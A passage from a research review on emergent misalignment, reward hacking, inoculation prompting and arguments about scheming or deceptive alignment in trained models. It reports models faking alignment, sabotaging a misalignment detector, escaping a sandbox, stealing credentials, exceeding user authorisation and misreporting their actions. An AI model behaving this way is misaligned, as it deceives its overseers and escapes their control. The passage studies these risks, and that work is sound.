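Mixing in good advice did not work. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour effectively. The team therefore penalised changes on other topics directly, by minimising

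$$L_{\text{med}}(\theta) + c\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}_x(\theta)\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{med}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, $x$ is an example from another topic, and $\mathrm{KL}_x$ is the KL divergence on $x$ from the original chat model. The weight $c$ had to be large because, with a smaller weight, training still found the general solution and the penalty only kept it too weak to show in the model's answers. The model gave no misaligned general answers until the team scaled up the learned parameter changes.

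### Efficiency and stability

The network can therefore learn the narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning does not find it. To see why, the team compared narrow and general solutions of three kinds, each changing only the 24th of the model's 48 layers. The simplest kind added one learned vector to the layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. The other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), one with rank 1 and the other with rank 32. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $AB$, the product of two thin matrices.

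*Efficiency* is the ability to reach a low training loss with a small parameter change. The team scaled each learned change by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical data at each resulting norm (size). The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one even when each was scaled by its best factor, and it usually needed a smaller norm. Gradient descent relied mostly on the proxy in the linear two-feature model for a similar reason, since the proxy could fit the data with a smaller weight.

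*Stability* is how well a solution survives random changes. The team replaced each learned vector or matrix $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise at right angles to $x$. If $y$ has the same length as $x$, so does $x'$, and the noise changes only the direction. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $x'$ keeps 80% of $x$. At every noise level and for all three kinds of change, the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solution.

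The team then took narrow models, removed the KL penalty and continued training on bad medical advice. Both the vector and the LoRA versions moved to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. So for these small adapters, no loss barrier was high enough to keep training from leaving the narrow solution.

This last experiment is better evidence than the comparison of losses. The general model had minimised the medical loss alone, while the narrow model had minimised the medical loss plus a penalty, so the general model ought to have had the lower medical loss. But once the penalty was gone, the narrow model was free to improve its fit on medical questions while leaving everything else alone, and training took it to the general solution instead. (Adding the penalty to a general model eventually made it narrow, which is less surprising, because the penalty pushes directly against the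 general solution.)

The 2026 paper keeps the conclusions that the general solution has lower loss and is more robust. It adds that the general solution is more influential on pre-training data, meaning that a change of a given norm alters the model's predictions on ordinary text more when it points in the general solution's direction. The authors suspect that pre-training has already given the model a strong concept of misalignment, which fine-tuning can easily amplify.

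In slides for a talk on the paper, Soligo and colleagues warn that their measures lack strong theoretical grounding, that they have not tested whether the measures predict how other models will generalise, and that they ran no pre-training experiments. Efficiency also depends on how one measures the size of a change. The general solution needed a smaller change in parameters but moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original chat model's, even on medical questions.

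### Why a broad change might fit narrow data better

The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because a model that gave exactly the same medical answers and behaved normally elsewhere would have the same loss on that data.

The team's tentative explanation is that a narrow model must classify each question as medical or not, and sometimes gets this wrong. Rare errors add a lot to the training loss when the model is confident in them. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer in the data a probability of 0.8, for a loss of $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.95 in 95% of cases, but 0.001 in the 5% where it misclassifies the question. Its average probability is higher than the general model's, at 0.90, but so is its average loss, at 0.39.

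The weak point of this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model in doubt could also treat borderline questions as medical without coming to admire dictators. The team had not measured whether a few large errors account for the gap in loss, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

An alternative explanation is that a change that applies to every input is easier to learn than one that depends on the input. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and learning the equivalent of that instruction may be easier than also learning when to follow it. Practical experience gives this some support, since models seem to need less data to pick up a new manner than to learn a rule such as "answer well only after a password". No controlled experiment has yet tested this explanation on the medical data.

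Researchers have tested more directly whether fine-tuning uses a representation the model already has. *Persona* accounts hold that a language model has learned from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad training examples make it act more like a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations and removes them throughout fine-tuning. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced broad misalignment. Removing them from the weight gradient instead of the activations had no effect.

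This is strong evidence that broad misalignment in that model depends on those directions. It does not show why training uses them when a narrower change would be enough. The efficiency and stability measurements address that question.

### Learning schedules, answer length and distance from the data

If a better-behaved solution exists at the same loss, a different route through training might reach it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice using several learning-rate schedules, which vary the step size during training. Some schedules lowered the step size smoothly, some periodically reset it to a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest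 gap between such runs was small and shrank as they tested more answers, as expected if it was mostly sampling error.

This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that ordinary training does not reach the narrow solution, but the search covered only one dataset and varied only the schedule. Zhang and colleagues cannot tell whether the runs ended in the same minimum or in different minima that all produce misbehavior.

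They also fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of what looks like learning malice may therefore be forgetting earlier safety training, which fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the effect is. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. The bad advice made the model broadly misaligned at first, and just 40 examples of good advice restored it. After that, more bad advice had little effect, as if the model had become resistant. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

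Answer length therefore accounts for much of the apparent recovery, but not for the original misalignment, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. They also found no consistent link between misbehaviour and the sudden changes in LoRA parameters reported in earlier work. Their experiments focus on one model and one topic, but they are still a good reason to distrust claims that a few good examples can realign a misaligned model.

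In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) accept the effect but argue that it is ordinary generalisation. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each of 822 test prompts were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning.

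That figure overstates how well one could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Many other layers also showed the correlation. For three of the four datasets, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to be closer to the training data, which may explain part of the pattern.

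Their other experiments are stronger evidence that the training data matter. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, kept the content but cut broad misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Soligo and colleagues had found that different harmful datasets changed a model in very similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Li and colleagues found a similar value for medical and financial advice (0.77 in one model), but −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned.

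So there may be no single direction for misalignment that every harmful dataset amplifies. Li and colleagues go further and reject the persona account, because a model told to act evil behaves badly however close the prompt is to the training data. But fine-tuning could still strengthen a malicious character more for some prompts than for others. A set of directions can also be necessary for misalignment in one fine-tuned model without carrying over to another. Distance from the training data could predict where misalignment spreads even if it spreads because the general solution is more efficient than the narrow one.

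### Misalignment that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations, and found that the helpful data can hide misalignment. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then repeated the questions but told the models to answer inside a Python string, a format resembling the insecure code. With only 20% insecure code in training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%.

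A second dataset contained ordinary recipes, except that every recipe with fish included a poisonous ingredient. A model trained on it answered "I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but gave misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time. After training on the insecure code, further training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations did not remove the dependence on context.

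These models learned something between the narrow and general solutions. Their misbehavior was more serious than anything in their training examples, but it appeared only in contexts that resembled those examples. This shows that models can learn to limit a behavior to certain contexts when the training data contain clear counterexamples. Mixing in good advice was much less effective in the medical experiments, perhaps because a medical question looks more like an everyday question than a coding template does. Li and colleagues' distance measurements are consistent with this explanation, but the two experiments also used different models.

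### Reward hacking and the training prompt

The same kind of spread can begin without harmful examples. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way the designer did not intend, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to do this in the company's real coding environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pursue harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When asked to help with the code for the safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave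 well in chat but not in programming tasks.

The training reward checked only whether the code passed its tests, so nothing in it favoured sabotage. The researchers then changed the training prompt but not the reward. Prompts that prohibited hacking led to far more misalignment, while prompts that permitted or encouraged hacking greatly reduced it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes a set of such prompts. They include a request to hack because this will help find faults in the training environments, and a warning that "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would use such hacks.

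The update rule allows for this difference because the prompt is part of the situation $s$ in REINFORCE's $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, so the same answer with the same reward produces a different update under a different prompt. Rewarding a hack that the prompt permits strengthens cheating as a way of following instructions, while rewarding one that the prompt forbids also strengthens disobedience.

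Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketch a mathematical model of it in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*. In a simplified version, a language model shows a bad trait at level 0.1 normally and 0.9 when instructed to, and training pushes the trait to 1. Training has to add 0.9 without the instruction but only 0.1 with it. The trait then ends at 0.2 on ordinary prompts if the 0.1 increase carries over fully. A good trait that the instruction does not affect still increases by the full amount.

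On this account, the trait remains at full strength when the instruction is present, and experiments confirm that inoculation leaves such triggers behind. In *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default but became misaligned when told "You are evil". They also became misaligned to some degree when told that they write insecure code, or even that they write secure code. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning could trigger misbehaviour, which the simple model does not predict. The triggers weakened but persisted when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

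Anthropic also notes that a good inoculation prompt is hard to choose in advance, and that repeated passes over the training data sometimes weaken the effect. According to The Decoder, the company still uses the technique in training its Claude models, as a backstop against hacks it fails to detect.

### A partial reproduction with open models

Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's experiment because they lack its models and training environments. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried the closest alternative in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems that could be solved with any of three hacks. Some models learned about the hacks from the prompt and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles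 and blog posts.

The models usually learned to hack, but the misbehaviour spread unevenly. In the four document-trained runs that learned to hack, the average misalignment score ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, on which one run misbehaved 65% of the time. Training on the documents had already raised the score for two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, so reward hacking cannot explain all of the misalignment.

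It was also unclear whether inoculation helped. Golechha and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model under six prompts. The model learned to hack under all of them, and did so fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking. Its rates of misbehaviour on two tests were highest with inoculation prompts. However, these runs included a KL penalty, which the team later found could reduce the spread of misalignment, so they are a weak test of inoculation.

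The authors suggest that a model with only three hacks to learn can memorise them, whereas a greater variety might make a general tendency to seek reward the simpler solution. They also suspect that weaker models associate cheating less strongly with being bad. Both ideas would explain why misalignment spread more clearly in Anthropic's experiments, but neither has been tested. A KL penalty also made some models hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, so misalignment may appear to have spread less in those runs partly because it was harder to detect.

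### Two frontier cases from 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic tried a larger version of the experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the model escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded that advice. The starting model never carried out unauthorised attacks.

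The misbehaviour was more selective than in the 2025 study. The model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Ordinary alignment tests would largely miss such a model, as Qi and colleagues found with theirs. They conclude only tentatively that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent real incidents. Comparing the model with its starting point does not separate the effect of hackable rewards from that of large-scale reinforcement learning in general. Repeating the training in the same environments, repaired so that their rewards cannot be hacked, could separate the two.

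On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI finds it hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still encouraging it to push through obstacles.

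That description would fit conflicting rewards, a hackable reward, or a habit of persistence that spread from tasks where it was appropriate. OpenAI has not said which, if any, was responsible. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will investigate the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

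## Arguments about which goals training will produce in more capable systems

The agents that learned the wrong goal in mazes and platform games had no information about their own training. A more capable system might have that information and do well in training so that it could pursue some other goal later. Researchers' estimates of how likely this is, based on what they know about training, differ widely. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives this a probability of about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than human level and understands its own situation. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance that such behaviour emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

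### Networks that search

Hubinger and colleagues set out the standard argument in 2019. They argue that on some tasks, training will favour a network that itself searches through actions or plans for ones that score well by some internal criterion. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Training selects networks by their outputs, so any mesa-objective that leads to good outputs on the training data achieves a low loss. Training is likely to reach one that is simple or easy to find, which may not be the training objective.

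Their main reason for expecting search is that it copes well with variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose that training can supply $P$ bits in all, and that the network will meet $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on a search procedure that supplies $x$ bits in whatever situation arises, and divide the rest among ready-made rules for the $N$ situations. Each situation then receives

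$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits. With $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, for example, the best choice is $x = N/2$ as long as $N$ is at most 200. For 10 kinds of situation, search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits. For 200 kinds it supplies all 100, twice as many as rules alone could.

A preference for short programs could also favour search, even if training uses only one maze, because a general method for finding paths takes less space than a list of every turn through a long maze.

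Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, so a rule learned in one often helps in another. They also describe pressures against search. A limit on computing time favours ready-made rules. A search procedure may also bring no benefit until most of it is in place, so small gradient steps might never produce it.

An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a network searches. The up-then-left rule in the cheese gridworld, for example, involves no search. Evidence of search has to come from inside networks, and results from small ones may not carry over, because the argument is that search arises only where tasks are varied enough to need it. Language-model agents write out and compare plans in text, but the aim of that search often comes from the user's prompt, so it need not be a fixed objective that training put in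 the weights.

Even a system that searches may not pursue its internal objective in any general way. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that more search would lead it to odd plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than to blackmailing the hospital. Such plans would still harm patients, but they involve no hidden scheme. The example is less reassuring about a system that can work out the consequences of actions unlike any in its training data, since its search would not be limited to plans that exploit a classifier.

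### Proxies that fit the loss

Hubinger and colleagues use an example to show that training may fail to separate two objectives even when the data contain enough information to do so. Suppose that in training a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else does. If the reward is for light, it arrives only after the delay, so the data are enough to determine that the reward depends on the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that aims to press the button will press it as often as one that aims to light the lamp, so both earn the same reward.

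The experiments with coins, cheese and keys support the claim that several objectives can fit the same training, but they do not establish how many would still fit after much more varied training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in even a few training levels made a large difference, and developers train language models on many kinds of tasks.

More goals are proxies for the training objective than match it exactly, so some proxy is probably simpler than the objective itself. A proxy can also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain needs no such reasoning. A network pursuing a proxy also has less to learn. It has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the training objective it may also need to model how the proxy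 affects that objective. Gradient steps favor changes that help immediately, so Hubinger and colleagues expect proxies to tend to appear first.

Experiments on simplicity bias are relevant here, but they compare visible features such as an object's colour and shape. Nobody knows how to compare goals in a language model the same way, such as wanting to help a user and wanting the user's approval. Carlsmith objects that discussions often leave unclear both what simplicity means and how SGD selects for it. Pre-training may also weaken the point about missing parts, because a language model learns about human wishes from text before anyone trains it to act on them.

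Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an analogy but warn against relying on it. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet some people choose not to have children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that future AI systems trained by methods like today's would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises them for supporting this claim with the evolution analogy and no testable theory. The criticism applies less to Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument, because experiments could disprove its claims about search and the order of learning.

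### Good performance for the sake of another goal

A system with the wrong mesa-objective might still score well in training, because scoring badly would lead training to change it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. It is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can change the agent after each of the first two episodes but not later, and if the agent goes to B in either one, training makes it go to A from then on. An agent that takes this into account does best by going to A twice and then to B three times, since going to B in the first episode would get it only one visit there.

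The agent does not need to know when training ends. If it cannot tell the episodes apart, going to B with probability 0.6 in each one gives an average of 1.13 visits, which is still more than it would get by going to B immediately.

Deceptive alignment requires a system to have goals that extend beyond the next parameter update, to understand that training selects it for some objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Carlsmith calls systems *schemers* if they understand their training and perform well in it to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A perfect schemer and an aligned system have the same training loss, since both give the same outputs. Their gradients may still differ, because a gradient depends on how the network computes its outputs.

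The small agents in the earlier experiments did not meet these conditions. REINFORCE credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so its update does not directly favour goals that span episodes. Hubinger and colleagues think such goals are most plausible where the task requires planning across episodes, and Carlsmith expects developers to have reasons to train for long time horizons. Testing whether a model recognises that it is in training, and how far ahead its goals reach, would give direct evidence of whether it meets these conditions.

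Fine-tuned language models come closer to meeting the conditions. The models trained on insecure code or bad medical advice mostly misbehaved openly, which a schemer would avoid. Anthropic's 2025 model that learned to cheat on coding tasks did pretend to be aligned, so language models can behave this way. But its training rewarded cheating directly, which explains its good scores without assuming a plan to protect some other goal.

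### Counting goals

Carlsmith argues that if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would give a system a reason to do well, while a system that is not scheming needs a much more specific goal to score equally well. The strict version of this *counting argument* says that schemers outnumber non-schemers among high-scoring systems, so SGD will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version more compelling, which gives scheming substantial weight because there are many possible routes to it, unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, includes a similar condition in the general form of the argument, which says that the larger class is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller one.

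Belrose and Pope reply that a parallel argument leads to the false conclusion that a network trained on some addition problems will fail on new ones. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A network that has seen the right sum for 992 pairs could give any of 19,999 possible sums for each of the others, so almost all functions that fit the training data fail on new problems. Networks that fail in this way can also be produced in practice. In an experiment Belrose and Pope cite, researchers deliberately produced image classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data but close to chance on a test. Many of these were near the network that ordinary SGD reached, which scored 98.5% on the test.

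They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. The answer then depends on how one divides up the outcomes. A die can have any orientation as it falls, for example, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner.

Several commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger, replied that it criticises the wrong count. SGD chooses parameter settings, and far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings can predict that networks generalise.

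Such a count depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of solution. If 1,000 schemer goals and one aligned goal fit the training data, and all are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.9%. Now suppose each extra bit of description halves a solution's weight, and each schemer needs 20 more bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good performance in training. The chance of a schemer falls to 0.1%. With 5 extra bits, it is 97%.

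Nobody has measured the real difference. A comment under the essay, apparently by Steven Byrnes and written after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, argues that the difference should not count for much in a powerful system. Such a system can already plan ahead and deceive, whether or not it is a schemer. The commenter accepts that deception also takes more computation while the system runs, but thinks this might be negligible evidence against scheming.

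The commenter also challenges the use of CoinRun in this debate. Another commenter had noted that a few randomly placed coins were enough to make the agent seek coins, although countless stranger rules would have fitted the same levels. The first commenter replied that scheming was far beyond those agents, and that a system capable of it could fetch every coin in training whatever its real goal, so moving the coins would not expose or correct that goal.

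SGD's success in avoiding overfitted solutions would be evidence that it also avoids schemers if the same cause applied to both. But a schemer may pursue one goal consistently during and after training, which is not overfitting in any obvious sense. Belrose and Pope also give reasons specific to schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little under small changes in input, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Deep networks also act like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement.

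Both points are weaker for current language models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on poisoned fish recipes and showed that training can produce behaviour that depends on a small cue, although their training data contained the cue and a schemer would have to find its own. Models that reason in writing can also work through many more steps than a single pass through the network allows.

### The order in which training builds knowledge and goals

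The counting argument compares finished systems without accounting for how training reaches them. Whether this is reasonable depends on *path dependence*, the extent to which similar training runs produce different systems because of what happened along the way. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk, Hubinger considered high and low path dependence separately, though he allowed that the truth may lie in between. The BERT runs that learned different rules from the same data are evidence for high path dependence. Evidence for low path dependence includes the correlation between SGD and random sampling, and *grokking*, where a network trained on arithmetic performs badly for a long time and then converges on an exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

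Carlsmith treats training with low path dependence as finding the simplest solution that fits the data. Schemers might have an advantage in this case, because many goals would serve them equally well and training could settle on a very simple one. Carlsmith thinks the advantage is small, because a schemer and an aligned system both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. The schemer can be simpler only because it doesn't need the part that makes one of those concepts its goal.

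The order in which a system learns things matters more when path dependence is high. *Distillation of How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of the talk, says that even the most likely route to an aligned system begins with a proxy goal. Training improves the system's goal and its understanding of the world together, until at some point the system understands its own training. If its goal is still wrong by then and concerns outcomes far enough in the future, the system has a reason to score well so that training does not change the goal. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change. If training corrects the goal before the system gains this understanding, the system has no wrong goal to protect.

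Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a system may understand the intended objective before adopting it as its own goal, because it can use information in its inputs immediately, while current gradient methods correct its goal only slightly after each mistake. Pre-training complicates this because a language model learns about human values and AI training from text before developers train it as an assistant. It could therefore adopt the intended objective early, but it could also know enough to game its training from the start.

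In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton assumes this kind of training and identifies four properties that deceptive alignment requires, including goal-directed behaviour. Carlsmith questions whether SGD could turn an ordinary system into a schemer through small changes that each improve the reward. He suggests that developers could reduce the risk by doing more intensive adversarial training before the system understands its own situation, searching for cases where a wrong goal leads to bad behaviour.

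Repeating training runs with different seeds and training orders would measure path dependence directly. The evidence so far is mixed. Brown and Young's maze agents kept goals from the first stage of training, but in another study, varying the learning-rate schedule did not lead a fine-tuned language model to a clearly better-behaved solution at similar loss. Neither study tested whether a system came to understand its training before it had the correct goal, and the fine-tuning study started from a model that pre-training had already shaped.

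Low path dependence is not reassuring in itself. If nearly every training run produces the same kind of system, a developer who gets a schemer cannot expect retraining with another random seed to give a different result.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner applies his chisel comparison to reinforcement learning. He argues that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function is not best understood as a statement of how good different outcomes are. If he is right, we cannot conclude that a system will try to take control of its reward just because it was trained with reinforcement learning. Most of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 argument is unaffected by this objection, because they also think the learned objective may differ from the reward.

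*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A clear case is an agent with a built-in planner and a separate model that predicts reward, since it chooses actions based on the predicted reward. Hubinger and colleagues note, however, that in such designs the training data do not determine what the model will predict in new kinds of situation.

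The case of language models is less clear. Pretraining includes text about rewards and graders, so later training could strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader will accept, whereas a small agent that starts from random weights has no concept of reward to strengthen. The reward-seeking model that Qi and colleagues trained in 2026 behaved roughly like this. Most reward hacking is weaker evidence, because a model that writes the expected test results into its code may be trying to pass the tests or to earn the reward. Researchers could distinguish these goals by offering the model a choice between finishing a task without reward and earning reward without finishing it.

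### The cost of an ulterior goal

Another objection to the deceptive story is that gradient descent tends to remove machinery that does not help lower the loss. Carlsmith points out that schemers have to do extra reasoning, such as deciding to play along with training and looking for chances to escape or misbehave safely. If a network can do only a fixed amount of computation, this reasoning leaves less for the task. He guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

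Hubinger and colleagues had also described this extra computation, but they thought it might be small compared with what a complex task requires. Even if it is substantial, there may be no series of small improvements that leads from a schemer to a better model. The ulterior goal is also the schemer's reason for performing well, so weakening that goal without supplying another motive could raise the loss.

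However, if two ulterior goals lead to exactly the same behaviour in training, replacing one with the other leaves the loss unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the goal "crystallises", changing only through random drift or pressure towards simpler or faster computation. Carlsmith takes drift more seriously. He raises an objection, which he first heard from Katja Grace, that further training might move the system from one ulterior goal to another while its performance stayed high. If its goals and skills depend on the same interconnected habits, improving the skills may change the goals as well. Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would keep goals and skills separate, because a general planner with an interchangeable goal has to store a lot of information that is useless for its present task.

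A system would have less reason to scheme if its goal drifted, since good performance would no longer protect that goal. Carlsmith considers exceptions, such as a system that wants AIs in general to gain power, or one whose successors are likely to have similar values anyway.

Researchers could test for drift by training a model to have a hidden long-term goal, then continuing with ordinary training and checking whether the goal survives. Soligo and colleagues ran partly similar experiments, in which narrowly misaligned models became more broadly misaligned under further training, but those models were not protecting a goal. In the proposed test, the inserted goal may also be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by itself.

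Carlsmith suggests that if the extra reasoning does put schemers at a disadvantage, developers could increase that disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure and forcing them to reason in text that people can read. But according to Hubinger and colleagues, time pressure can also favour a proxy over the training objective, because the proxy takes less computation to pursue.
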